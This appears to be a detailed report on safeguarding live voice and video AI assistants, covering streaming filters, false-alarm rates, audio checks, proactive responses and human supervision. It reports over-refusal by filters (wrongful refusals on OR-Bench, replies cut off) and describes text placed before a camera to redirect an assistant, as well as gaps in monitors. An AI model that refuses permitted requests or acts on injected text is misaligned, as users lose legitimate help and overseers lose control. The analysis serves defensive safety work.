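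On a set of jailbreak attempts, PGuard and the reviewer together scored 96.72 out of 100, against 95.16 for PGuard alone. This is weak evidence that adding the reviewer helps, because the published percentages could have come from a test with as few as 62 unsafe items, in which the reviewer only removed two false alarms. The reviewer couldn't have caught anything PGuard missed, since it only received what PGuard had flagged.

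According to Lin and colleagues, production systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly divide the work between a lightweight filter and a second model, and DeepMind's filter passes less than 10 percent of traffic to the second model. To catch what the filter misses, the second model has to follow the entire conversation. This takes more computation, but the model can be slow when the danger builds up over minutes, as when a caller gradually coaxes an assistant into a role it should refuse. It would still react too late to stop a single dangerous sentence.

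### How false alarms add up

A filter that makes a mistake in only one check out of a thousand sounds reliable. But a filter that runs every 200 milliseconds, once per micro-turn, makes 3,000 checks in a ten-minute call. If each check has a probability *p* of wrongly stopping the speech, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1 percent and 3,000 checks, the chance is 95 percent. A filter that checks once per 15-word sentence makes 100 checks in the same time, which lowers the chance to 9.5 percent.

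| One check every | Checks in ten minutes | Chance of a wrongful stop at 0.1% per check | Error rate needed to keep that chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 0.4 seconds (one word) | 1,500 | 78% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 6 seconds (one sentence) | 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |

The table assumes that the assistant talks throughout and, more importantly, that every check makes its mistakes independently of the others. In reality, consecutive checks judge nearly the same words, so their mistakes are not independent. Lin and colleagues found that over 95 percent of the items flagged by the running-average version of PGuard had at least 20 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5. Many of those items were presumably harmful, but a mistaken score could persist in the same way.

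If false alarms come in runs of 20 checks while the overall rate stays at 0.1 percent, a ten-minute call with 3,000 checks has an average of 0.15 runs instead of three separate alarms. The chance of at least one wrongful stop then falls from 95 to 14 percent.

The same correlation weakens a common remedy, which is to stop a reply only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Qwen3Guard's streaming filter uses this rule, and Kavumba and colleagues adopted it for most of their tests. The rule would reduce the 95 percent to 0.3 percent if errors were independent, but it changes almost nothing if they come in runs of 20.

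Correlated errors also affect the same people repeatedly. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might be cut off on most calls, while someone who only asks about trains never is.

Published false-alarm rates usually refer to whole replies, so they can't go straight into the table. They also vary widely with the material. The versions of PGuard wrongly stopped 0.14 to 0.24 percent of replies to simple instructions, but 4.4 to 5.4 percent of replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Again assuming independence, a call with 20 replies has a 4 percent chance of at least one wrongful stop if the rate is 0.2 percent, and a 64 percent chance if it is 5 percent.

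Even results for the same filter can differ. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming filter led to wrongful refusals on 22.7 percent of the hard questions in OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution. Lin and colleagues report a rate of 0.13 percent for the same filter's checks on replies in OR-Bench. The two teams used different replies and counting methods, and probably different questions. A developer would learn more by running a filter on recordings from the service it is meant to protect.

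### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript filter can classify every word correctly and still miss the danger. If a ten-year-old asks an assistant to play a flirtatious character, the transcript may look like a request from an adult. A transcript of "I'm fine" can't show that the speaker is crying. A scream or the sound of someone loading a gun may add no words to the transcript. When two people talk at once, the transcript has to put their words in some order, so a "no" spoken over the assistant's question can end up attached to the wrong sentence.

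Early checks on the sound itself were narrow. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT‑4o described a classifier that ran while the model was speaking and blocked the output if the voice no longer matched the preset one. This guarded against the model imitating somebody but didn't check what the model was saying.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a broader filter with two paths. SoundGuard checks the audio itself for dangerous sounds, children's voices and the voices of public figures. ContentGuard transcribes the speech and checks the text. A final step combines the two results according to the service's rules. For example, a platform might allow sexual content in an adult's voice but would block the same words in a child's voice.

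To test it, the researchers gathered the published rules of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and created over 10,000 labelled clips in 17 languages. Some clips combine speech with sound effects, and others use cloned celebrity voices or synthetic children's voices. The set also includes harmless clips that a filter might wrongly flag, such as sirens in a film.

Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard was 15 percent more accurate than Gemini 3 acting as a judge, with nearly half the delay. Gemini 3 is a large general-purpose model, so half its delay could still be long compared with the few milliseconds a text filter takes. ContentGuard also has to wait for a transcript, and SoundGuard needs enough audio to recognise a voice. For live speech, both waits count towards *w*.

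The researchers kept an unsafe clip only if an ordinary transcript filter had failed to flag it. The test set is therefore useful for studying what transcript filters miss, but it can't show how often they miss something in real calls. Many of the voices are also synthetic, so the results may not hold for a real child speaking into a cheap phone in a noisy kitchen.

Other teams use audio-capable chat models such as GPT-Audio or Qwen3-Omni as judges. Kang and colleagues argue that these models are expensive to run, are sensitive to how the developer words the instructions, and have safety rules written mostly for text. AudioGuard also has a gap in its coverage of overlapping speech, as its main categories concern the speaker, the words and background sounds.

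### The dispute over cascaded systems

Companies that sell transcription and speech synthesis as separate components argue that the cascade's written reply makes it safer, because an application can check the text before anyone hears it. Companies that sell speech-to-speech models instead emphasize, as OpenAI's engineers do, that the cascade loses tone.

The argument for cascades is sound for harm that lies in the words. The published results for text filters also apply more directly to a cascade, since nobody has tested SentGuard, StreamGuard, FreoStream or PGuard on speech. But a cascade has its full advantage only if the application waits for the complete reply before speaking. If it starts speaking the first sentence while the language model is still writing the third, which is a natural way to reduce the delay, it has to judge unfinished replies like any other streaming system.

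A text check doesn't protect against harm that lies in the sound, whichever design it is part of. For example, an approved sentence can still come out in a cloned voice. On the input side, a cascade can add a filter like SoundGuard next to its transcriber, so the safety system can have access to tone even though the language model doesn't.

*Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) describes a full-duplex system in which a language model takes in encoded speech every 80 milliseconds and writes two streams of text in parallel, a transcript of the user and its own reply. Both streams feed back into the model, and a separate synthesiser turns the reply into sound. The reply text isn't aligned word by word with the speech, so it can run ahead. The paper presents this as a way to show users a preview of the answer. A filter could use the same head start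 to check the reply before it is spoken, though the time available would vary from moment to moment.

A system like this is speech-to-speech on the input side and resembles a cascade on the output side. For a filter on the words, the important difference between voice systems is whether the text comes first and determines the sound, or is a transcript made during or after the speech. Such a transcript can arrive late and can differ from what the listener heard.

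A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same spoken requests, filter and permitted delay. It would measure how many seconds of harmful speech listeners heard, how many harmless replies were cut off, and how often each system missed a danger audible only in the voice. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the claims on both sides rest on how the systems are built rather than on measurements of how much harm gets through.

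## Systems that respond to what they see

A *proactive response* is speech or action that a system starts because of something it perceives, with no new request from the user. For example, someone props a phone on the kitchen counter and says "Tell me when the water boils", and minutes later the phone announces that the water is boiling.

A fast reply follows a question, which a program can check at the time and a reviewer can later compare with the answer. A proactive response, such as the announcement about the water, is triggered by a change in the picture, under a standing instruction the user gave four minutes earlier. The instruction can also be much vaguer. In ByteDance's espresso demonstration, the user doesn't ask about each step, but the model comments on the finished coffee and suggests a shorter extraction next time.

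*OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark paper, counts a response as proactive only if the model decides when to respond. Developers can approximate this by having a program prompt a turn-based model every second to decide whether to respond. Software can still log or block each complete output from that setup, whereas a full-duplex model decides internally when to respond.

### What is left for a filter to check

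The instruction "Tell me when the water boils" would pass any input filter. The phone then processes four minutes of video, or 1,200 slices of 200 milliseconds, any of which could trigger a spoken response. A filter would have to judge each slice together with the instruction, because both can be harmless on their own. "Tell me when someone comes to the door" is a reasonable request if the camera faces the user's own hallway. If the user later turns the camera towards a neighbour's door, the same instruction becomes a request for surveillance.

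Judging what the user authorised also becomes harder. In ByteDance's museum demonstration, the user asks for a reminder when a particular bronze screen stand comes into view, so a reviewer can check whether the stand was there. "Help me with dinner" is much less clear. It probably covers a warning that the pan is smoking, but may not cover telling a flatmate to move away from the stove, let alone switching off a connected hob. Instructions can also become outdated. A user who asked for a running commentary while cooking alone may not want it once guests arrive, but may forget to cancel it.

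Output filters can still judge whatever the system says. If the pot boils over and the phone stays silent, they have nothing to judge.

### Benchmarks for speaking at the right moment

Thinking Machines adapted three existing video tests to measure this ability. In each, the model hears an instruction and then watches a video.

- **RepCount-A:** The model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud. It passes if the last number it says, after the second-to-last repetition, is within one of the true count. Earlier numbers don't affect the grade, so a pass doesn't prove that the model kept pace.
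- **Charades:** The model says "start" and "stop" as a person begins and finishes an action. The score is the overlap between the model's interval and the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. If someone sweeps the floor from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks 12 to 22, it scores 8/12, or 0.67.
- **ProactiveVideoQA:** The model hears a question whose answer appears only later in the video, and the score depends on both accuracy and timing. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ProactiveVideoQA*, designed the original test.

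On ProactiveVideoQA, Thinking Machines' model scored 33.5 out of 100. A model that never speaks scores 25.0, so 33.5 is about a ninth of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. Thinking Machines says no other model could meaningfully do any of the three tasks, which is unsurprising because most of its rivals relied on turn detectors that use only sound.

*OmniInteract* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models through their own live interfaces. It streamed 250 recordings in which people speak their requests aloud, and marked 1,430 points where the model should respond, each with a trigger, a time window and a target answer. Scores run from 0 to 1, rewarding prompt and correct answers and penalising missed or unwanted speech. The best overall score was 0.368. When one instruction called for several responses over time, as in guiding someone through a task, the best score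 was 0.052.

In 120 cases, the user gave the model a standing instruction to watch for an event, then asked an unrelated question before the event happened. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live failed to return to the first task in 119 of them. Someone who asks the phone to watch the water and then asks how long to boil an egg may have ended the watch without knowing it.

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, tests whether models use what they see during ordinary conversation. It uses 237 clips from real video calls, covering 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour, such as looking away while pausing to think. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 5. The human reference scored 4.20 and the best model 3.40. None of the seven models scored higher overall with the video than without it. Most models receive about one frame a second, which is too few to catch a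 signal that lasts a second or two. However, the one model with an adjustable frame rate got worse above two frames a second, so raising the rate isn't a simple remedy.

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, separates missed responses from late ones. It used 400 videos of everyday situations. In 110 of them, the right response was to stay silent throughout. The other 290 contained 555 moments that called for help. The best of 12 system configurations handled 4.48 percent of those 290 videos without any mistake, while four human volunteers averaged 53.1 percent.

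| System | Correct and on time | Correct but late | No reply at or after the moment | Stayed silent throughout when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 2.5% | 66.1% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 2.7% | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 0.9% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Human volunteers | 62.3% | Not reported | Not reported | 91.8% |

Few of these failures happened because the systems responded too late. When Hong and colleagues rescored the same recordings with every deadline extended by ten seconds, the share of moments handled correctly rose by at most six percentage points. Lack of understanding doesn't explain all of the failures either. Gemini chose the right content in 78 percent of multiple-choice questions about the videos, but gave correct, timely help at only 3.4 percent of the moments when it had to speak up unprompted.

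JoyAI has the opposite problem. It responded on time to most of the moments, usually with the wrong content, and never stayed silent throughout a video that called for silence. In *InteractionBench*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency. JoyAI spoke during 89.9 percent of the 69 videos in which the event the user asked about never happens. They also paired real events with near misses, such as a pot that simmers but doesn't boil. No open model passed even a third of these paired tests.

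### An alarm for a laboratory

When Thinking Machines announced its model, SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026) suggested using such a system to watch a laboratory and warn people of safety violations. The AI is then supervising the people, and any delay in its speech adds to the danger. A warning helps only if

*f + d + b + u + h < T*

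where *T* is the time from the first visible sign of danger to the accident, *f* the wait for the next video frame, *d* the time the model takes to start speaking, *b* the buffer, *u* the time it takes to say the warning, and *h* the time the person takes to act.

Suppose the camera sends one frame a second, the model starts speaking 0.4 seconds later, and "Stop, the flame" takes 1.2 seconds to say. If the person needs another second to act, they respond up to 3.6 seconds after the danger appears, even without a buffer. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who starts climbing a cot rail about eight seconds before falling. An unbuffered warning would arrive in time, but a seven-second buffer would make it too late. In the paper's driving example, a collision follows 1.5 seconds after the car ahead brakes, so even an unbuffered warning would be too late.

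Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. They accepted a model's first warning only if it named the right hazard and came after the danger became visible but at least a second before the accident. The best model gave such a warning in 20.0 percent of the accident videos. First warnings that fell between the first sign of danger and the accident came a median of 1.7 seconds before the accident. The test didn't count the time models took to compute an answer. The fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds, so in live use a typical warning would come after the accident. Models built for live conversation start speaking much sooner, but the study didn't include Thinking Machines' model.

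Making the models more sensitive mostly produced warnings before any danger was visible. In ordinary driving videos, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per clip. In Omni-Life, repeating the full task to Gemini every five seconds raised its share of correct, timely responses from 3.4 to 20.5 percent. But its unwanted remarks also rose, from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute when it should have been silent. At that rate, people in a quiet laboratory would hear about 310 an hour and soon learn to ignore them.

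Laboratories are also difficult to monitor because many hazards are arrangements of objects rather than sudden events. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared how well seven models detected hazards in computer-generated laboratory pictures and in written descriptions of the same scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.62 on the pictures and 0.94 on the descriptions. It could apparently identify hazards when the scene was described in words, but often missed them in the pictures. The pictures were still images, so the comparison did not test timing.

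A laboratory can remove the buffer and keep the safety check by approving the warnings in advance. The model would choose from a short list of recorded phrases or sounds, and any explanation in its own words could follow after passing through the ordinary filter. This makes the wording safe, but the model can still choose the wrong alarm or none. Because silence can mean that the room is safe or that the model has missed something, the system should supplement gas detectors and human inspections, not replace them. Staff can also test it regularly with a harmless stand-in for each hazard.

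### Bystanders on camera

Another ByteDance demonstration shows four friends at dinner. The user introduces everyone, and SeedRealtime matches names to faces and keeps track of who says what. The user chose to start the session and can end it, but a stranger at the next table did not choose to take part and may not know that a camera is running.

Suppose a user says, "Tell me if you notice anything interesting", and the assistant says aloud, "The man behind you looks as if he's been crying." The instruction is harmless and an ordinary content filter would allow the reply, but the man and anyone else nearby can hear it.

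Some models readily comment on appearance. Mazumdar and colleagues found that in 87 percent of clips with video, Mini-Omni2, an open model, described the person in front of it instead of conversing. They tested it on participants in a call, but the same behavior would be more intrusive if the camera faced a crowded room.

ByteDance says SeedRealtime can avoid responding to unrelated chatter, and can also retain useful information from casual conversation and draw on it later. A bystander's words may therefore affect a later answer even if the model didn't react when it heard them. A rule about bystanders has to cover what the system remembers as well as when it speaks.

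A complete ban on mentioning other people would go too far, because a blind user needs to know that someone is standing on the stairs. A better rule would allow the assistant to mention a person's position or movement when it affects the user's safety, and prohibit unprompted remarks about a stranger's identity, appearance, mood or health. The rule would also need to restrict some standing instructions. Song and colleagues warn that a trigger such as "tell me when a person appears" can be used for surveillance.

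### Text in view of the camera

SeedRealtime's demonstrations also include reading a menu, an airport departure board and a research paper. Text often contains instructions, and an assistant should be able to read "Call now to claim your prize" aloud from a poster without making the call. Someone could also place text in front of a camera to redirect the system.

A filter that checks only the user's speech misses text that appears in the video. If the system acts on that text, a reviewer who has only a transcript of the conversation would see the action but not what prompted it. The model itself may also confuse the text with the user's speech, since designs such as Thinking Machines' combine speech, images and typed text in one sequence.

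An assistant can't practically ignore all the written instructions in a video, because a user may want help following a recipe. The user can say which document to follow, and the assistant can then read out its steps. But text in the video should never count as permission to act, and any action that needs approval should still wait for the user to approve it. This matters more as companies connect these models to other software. ByteDance, for example, plans for its model to make bookings and complete tasks.

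### Limits to set before a session

There may be no request to check at the moment a proactive system speaks or acts, so the developer and the user have to settle in advance what it may respond to. For the three cases above, the limits might look like this:

| Use | What may trigger speech | What may trigger action | What the system must ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory alarm | Hazards on a written list, such as an unattended flame | Sounding the alarm and paging a named person | Private conversation and anyone's appearance, except missing safety equipment |
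| Camera assistant in public | Things the user has named, and obstacles in the user's path | Nothing without a new request | Strangers' conversations, identities and moods |
| Assistant that reads signs, pages or screens | Passages the user asked for | Nothing on the authority of the text alone | Commands in the text, except steps in a document the user chose to follow |

A laboratory alarm that responds only to a written list of hazards will miss one that nobody foresaw. But telling the system to warn of "anything dangerous" leaves staff without a clear standard for testing it and makes false alarms more likely.

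A general sensitivity setting can't replace such a list. *MMDuet2* (2025), a paper on training models to time their responses, notes that with a badly chosen threshold a model may never reply or may keep repeating itself. When Song and colleagues changed the threshold of one model, VideoLLM-online, its timing score rose from 30.2 to 51.7 out of 100, but its score for staying silent fell from 56.4 to 18.4. Deleting replies at random removed useful replies along with unnecessary ones. A cap on remarks per minute could likewise block an important warning.

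Limits on speech depend partly on the model recognising the right event. If a kitchen assistant is told to speak only when a pot boils, software can cancel that instruction after an hour or remind the model of it after an unrelated question, but it can't make the model distinguish simmering from boiling. Limits on action are easier to enforce, because software outside the model can refuse any action the developer hasn't permitted. The assistant may wrongly announce that the pot is boiling, but it can't switch off the hob unless the developer has given it access.

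## Human supervision of a live session

*Live supervision* means that a person other than the user follows a session as it happens and has the power to step in. It is the traditional safeguard when software can't be trusted to judge what is safe. But when speech reaches the listener as the model produces it, there is a short argument that live supervision can't work:

1. The harm is complete within seconds.
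2. A supervisor needs longer than that to notice the problem, understand it and act.
3. So the supervisor can't prevent the harm.

The claim that human supervisors react too slowly is largely right, especially when one person covers many calls. Some harm does happen too fast to stop, such as when a PIN is read aloud to the wrong caller, but a fraud that takes ten minutes to carry out leaves time for a supervisor to step in.

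### How long people take to step in

The closest measurements of how quickly a human supervisor can step in come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, almost all in driving simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request to take over, or from a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

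The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long people take when they aren't in a hurry. In urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments to find out what speeds people up or slows them down.

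| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing an alert instead of only seeing one | 1.41 seconds faster (few experiments) |
| Having had their eyes closed | 1.19 seconds slower (few experiments) |

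Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, note in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could take much longer than these averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers acted, not how well.

Someone supervising speech has a harder task than a driver in one respect, because a driver can often see an obstacle at a glance, but a supervisor has to hear enough of a sentence to know that it is wrong. If a supervisor needs five seconds to notice, understand and act, an assistant speaking at 150 words a minute will say about twelve more words in that time. After telling a caller to a pharmacy line "Take four tablets now", it could add "then another four at bedtime, and a glass of wine is fine" before the supervisor cuts it off. A supervisor as fast as the average driver would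 still let about seven words through.

The five-second figure also applies only if the supervisor was already listening. A supervisor who opens the call because of an alert first has to find out what the call is about. A minute of conversation is about 150 words, which takes 36 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. In that time the assistant could say another 90 words.

### Long stretches with nothing to report

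A supervisor who listens continuously avoids that delay but has to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. If one ten-minute call in a thousand contains a dangerous sentence, a full-time listener hears one about every 167 working hours, or roughly once a month.

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A conversation is more interesting than a blank dial, but a supervisor who has heard 400 harmless calls about repeat prescriptions may still not listen closely to the next one.

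Automated warnings help people supervise a live session but introduce *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments showed it was wrong.

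A supervisor whose screen marks each call as low or high risk is in much the same position. If the filter misses the sentence about the tablets, the screen still shows low risk, and the supervisor has less reason to listen. The supervisor and the filter are therefore not two independent checks. An operator can measure how much the supervisor adds by occasionally staging a dangerous call that the filter is set to ignore and recording whether the supervisor catches it. These drills may also help supervisors react faster, just as drivers were faster the second time they took over.

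### One supervisor, many calls

Continuous listening is also far too expensive for a popular service. About 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features every week. If each of them talked for ten minutes a week, listening to all 25 million hours would take 625,000 people working 40 hours a week. Some of these users only dictate, so the real number would be smaller, but even a tenth of that workforce would be 62,500 people.

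If a filter selected one conversation in a thousand for a person to handle, and each took ten minutes, 625 people would be enough. The cost is that they might be busy when an alert arrives. Suppose each call produces an alert once every ten hours on average, and the supervisor spends an average of five minutes on each alert. The share of time the supervisor is busy is

ρ = *n* × *a* × *m*

where *n* is the number of simultaneous calls, *a* the alerts per call per hour, and *m* the hours spent on each alert. If alerts arrive at random and the time spent on them varies in the way that standard queueing models assume, the average wait is *m* × ρ/(1 − ρ).

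| Calls per supervisor | Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8% | 27 seconds |
| 40 | 4 | 33% | 2.5 minutes |
| 80 | 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 120 | 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Sharing alerts among supervisors shortens the wait. If ten supervisors share the alerts from 400 calls, instead of each handling 40 calls separately, each is still busy a third of the time, but only about one alert in 400 has to wait. A small company with one supervisor on the night shift can't get this benefit. Sharing also doesn't help when many alerts have the same cause, such as a faulty model update that makes every call go wrong at once.

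False alarms can take up time that a supervisor needs for real alerts. In the earlier example of calls with 20 replies, 4 or 64 percent of calls had at least one false alarm, depending on the filter's error rate. A supervisor with 40 simultaneous ten-minute calls handles 240 an hour. At the lower rate, there are about ten false alarms an hour, which take ten minutes to dismiss at one minute each. At the higher rate, there are more than 150, which is more than the supervisor can dismiss in an hour.

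### Harms that leave time

These delays don't matter if the harm develops more slowly than the supervisor responds. The durations below are illustrative, but they differ enough to change what a person can do.

| Harm | Time it takes | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a PIN to the wrong caller | About 2 seconds | Change the PIN afterwards |
| The assistant gives a wrong dose | Seconds to say, minutes or hours until the caller takes it | Correct the advice before the caller acts |
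| A fraudster uses a voice model to pose as the victim's bank | 5 to 30 minutes | End the call and alert the real bank |
| A user becomes suicidal during a conversation | Minutes to hours | Talk to the user or contact someone nearby |
| A user becomes dependent on a companion | Weeks or months | Change how the service behaves and encourage other contact |

The fraud takes time because the caller has to sound credible, frighten the victim and talk them through a transfer. Suppose the call lasts ten minutes and a filter raises an alert in the third minute, when the voice first mentions a "safe account". A supervisor who is free can read the last minute of the transcript in 36 seconds and end the call with more than six minutes to spare. If the supervisor is busy with other calls, a wait of two and a half minutes would still leave time to step in, but a wait of ten minutes would not. A few seconds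 of reaction time therefore make no difference, but giving the supervisor too many calls to cover can make the wait long enough for the victim to lose the money.

In a crisis, a trained person can also ask a frightened user where they are and stay on the line until help arrives. A software filter can stop a bad sentence, but it can't do this. Staying on the line takes much longer than five minutes, so a service that promises it needs more staff than one that only ends calls.

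Live supervision is poorly suited to catching emotional dependence, which develops too slowly to see in one session. A supervisor who hears a user wish an AI companion good night has no reason to intervene, even if that user has stopped seeing friends over the past two months. The pattern appears only across sessions, in usage records or stored conversations. OpenAI says it is starting to measure emotional reliance on GPT‑Live over longer periods, alongside the safeguards that act during a call.

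### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies already employ people to help many machines at once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, although the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once.

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it sends a specific question to a remote agent, whose advice it can follow or reject. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told a senator that agents don't steer or drive the cars. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says this has never happened outside training.

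Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars need this help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on letters from seven companies, reports that all seven refused to disclose it. Waymo's staffing limits the help to at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, because seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides in that time. The real figure must be lower, because agents also have idle time and other duties.

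The companies disclosed some of their network delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office found that the averages companies gave ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice. For a person supervising an AI's speech, a 250-millisecond delay each way would let through about one extra word, but the person's own reaction time matters much more.

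Remote advice can work despite slow human reactions because a self-driving car doesn't have to keep going while it waits. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a helper in time. A voice assistant can pause in a similar way by saying it needs to check with a colleague. Waiting is safe when the question is about a refund, but a long silence may be unsafe for a user in crisis, so the assistant needs an approved way to keep that person company until someone joins.

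Self-driving cars and voice assistants both have to detect when they need human help. A car can request help when it can't find a way through roadworks, but an assistant that confidently recommends the wrong dose won't request help because it hasn't detected a problem. A voice service therefore can't rely only on its model to call in a person. It also needs alerts from a separate filter and an easy way for the user to ask for a human.

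Adding a person can create new mistakes. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote helper, although it was able to reject such advice. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or a helper without an American driving licence was to blame, but doesn't establish either.

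In the critical commentary *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Operators of voice services can apply the same standard. The number of times a supervisor steps in is weak evidence of safety unless the operator also counts the dangerous calls the supervisor missed and the harmless calls the supervisor made worse.

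### Call centres and parents

Call centres have long supervised live speech between people. Their software commonly lets a supervisor listen silently, speak to the agent without the caller hearing, or join the conversation. When the agent is an AI system, the private remark becomes a written instruction to the model, such as "Don't discuss doses. Offer a pharmacist." The instruction can correct only what the model says afterwards, and the supervisor has to check that the model follows it.

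A transfer replaces the assistant with a person for the rest of the call. It suits harms that leave time for a person to step in, and many customer service departments already have the staff. The person taking over needs to know what the caller wants and what the assistant has promised, and needs access to the transcript. Without this information, they may join within three seconds but spend the next two minutes finding out why they were needed. Martens and Zhang identify the same gap between speed and quality in research on drivers. The assistant should also stop talking when the transfer happens, because a full-duplex model might otherwise respond to the person taking over.

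OpenAI lets parents who have linked their account to a teenager's decide whether the teenager may use ChatGPT Voice. These parents may also receive a notification in higher-risk situations involving signs of self-harm or suicidal intent. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), OpenAI says its systems and trained reviewers may trigger these notifications in cases of acute distress. In rare cases, they may also notify the police.

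The parent who gets the notification can't steer the conversation and may not see the message for an hour. By then it is too late to stop the AI from saying something, but the parent may still be able to protect the teenager, especially if the parent is in the next room. Automatic safeguards and crisis helpline information have to cover the time before the parent responds.

False alarms do harm here too. A teenager who was asking about the plot of a novel may face an alarming conversation at home and trust neither the assistant nor the parent afterwards. If a teenager is in danger from a parent, a correct alarm could do more harm than a false one. A trained reviewer can catch some of these mistakes, but review lengthens the delay and means another person reads a private conversation. A few minutes of review may be worthwhile in a crisis that develops over an hour, but emergency help can't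 wait for it if the teenager says they have already taken the pills.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency calls or screen job applicants, but a general voice assistant isn't high-risk just because it uses speech. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

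Some of these powers are more useful than others during a live call. If an AI system that answers emergency calls ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, a supervisor can reverse the ranking and send an ambulance. If it tells the caller to give the patient the wrong medicine, the supervisor can stop the system but can't undo what the caller has already heard. Article 14 sets no maximum response time and doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. It does require oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a stop button that nobody can press in time would be weak evidence of compliance.

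The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as the two above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

China has gone further for AI companions. Its rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction, including by voice and video. They exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering tools that don't involve such interaction.

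Article 11 of the draft measures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) required the provider to have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm. The provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called human takeover a "striking and logistically complicated requirement". Just Security reports that Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March. If one user in a thousand on a service of that size needed a 30-minute takeover each month, the takeovers would need about 1,100 full-time staff, before allowing for uneven demand at night. Singer and Sheehan also report the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger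 suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

The final text contains no takeover requirement. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full rules, Article 13 sets two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as a suicide attempt, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. This second duty also applies when the provider finds that a user is suffering a major financial loss, so it could cover some frauds.

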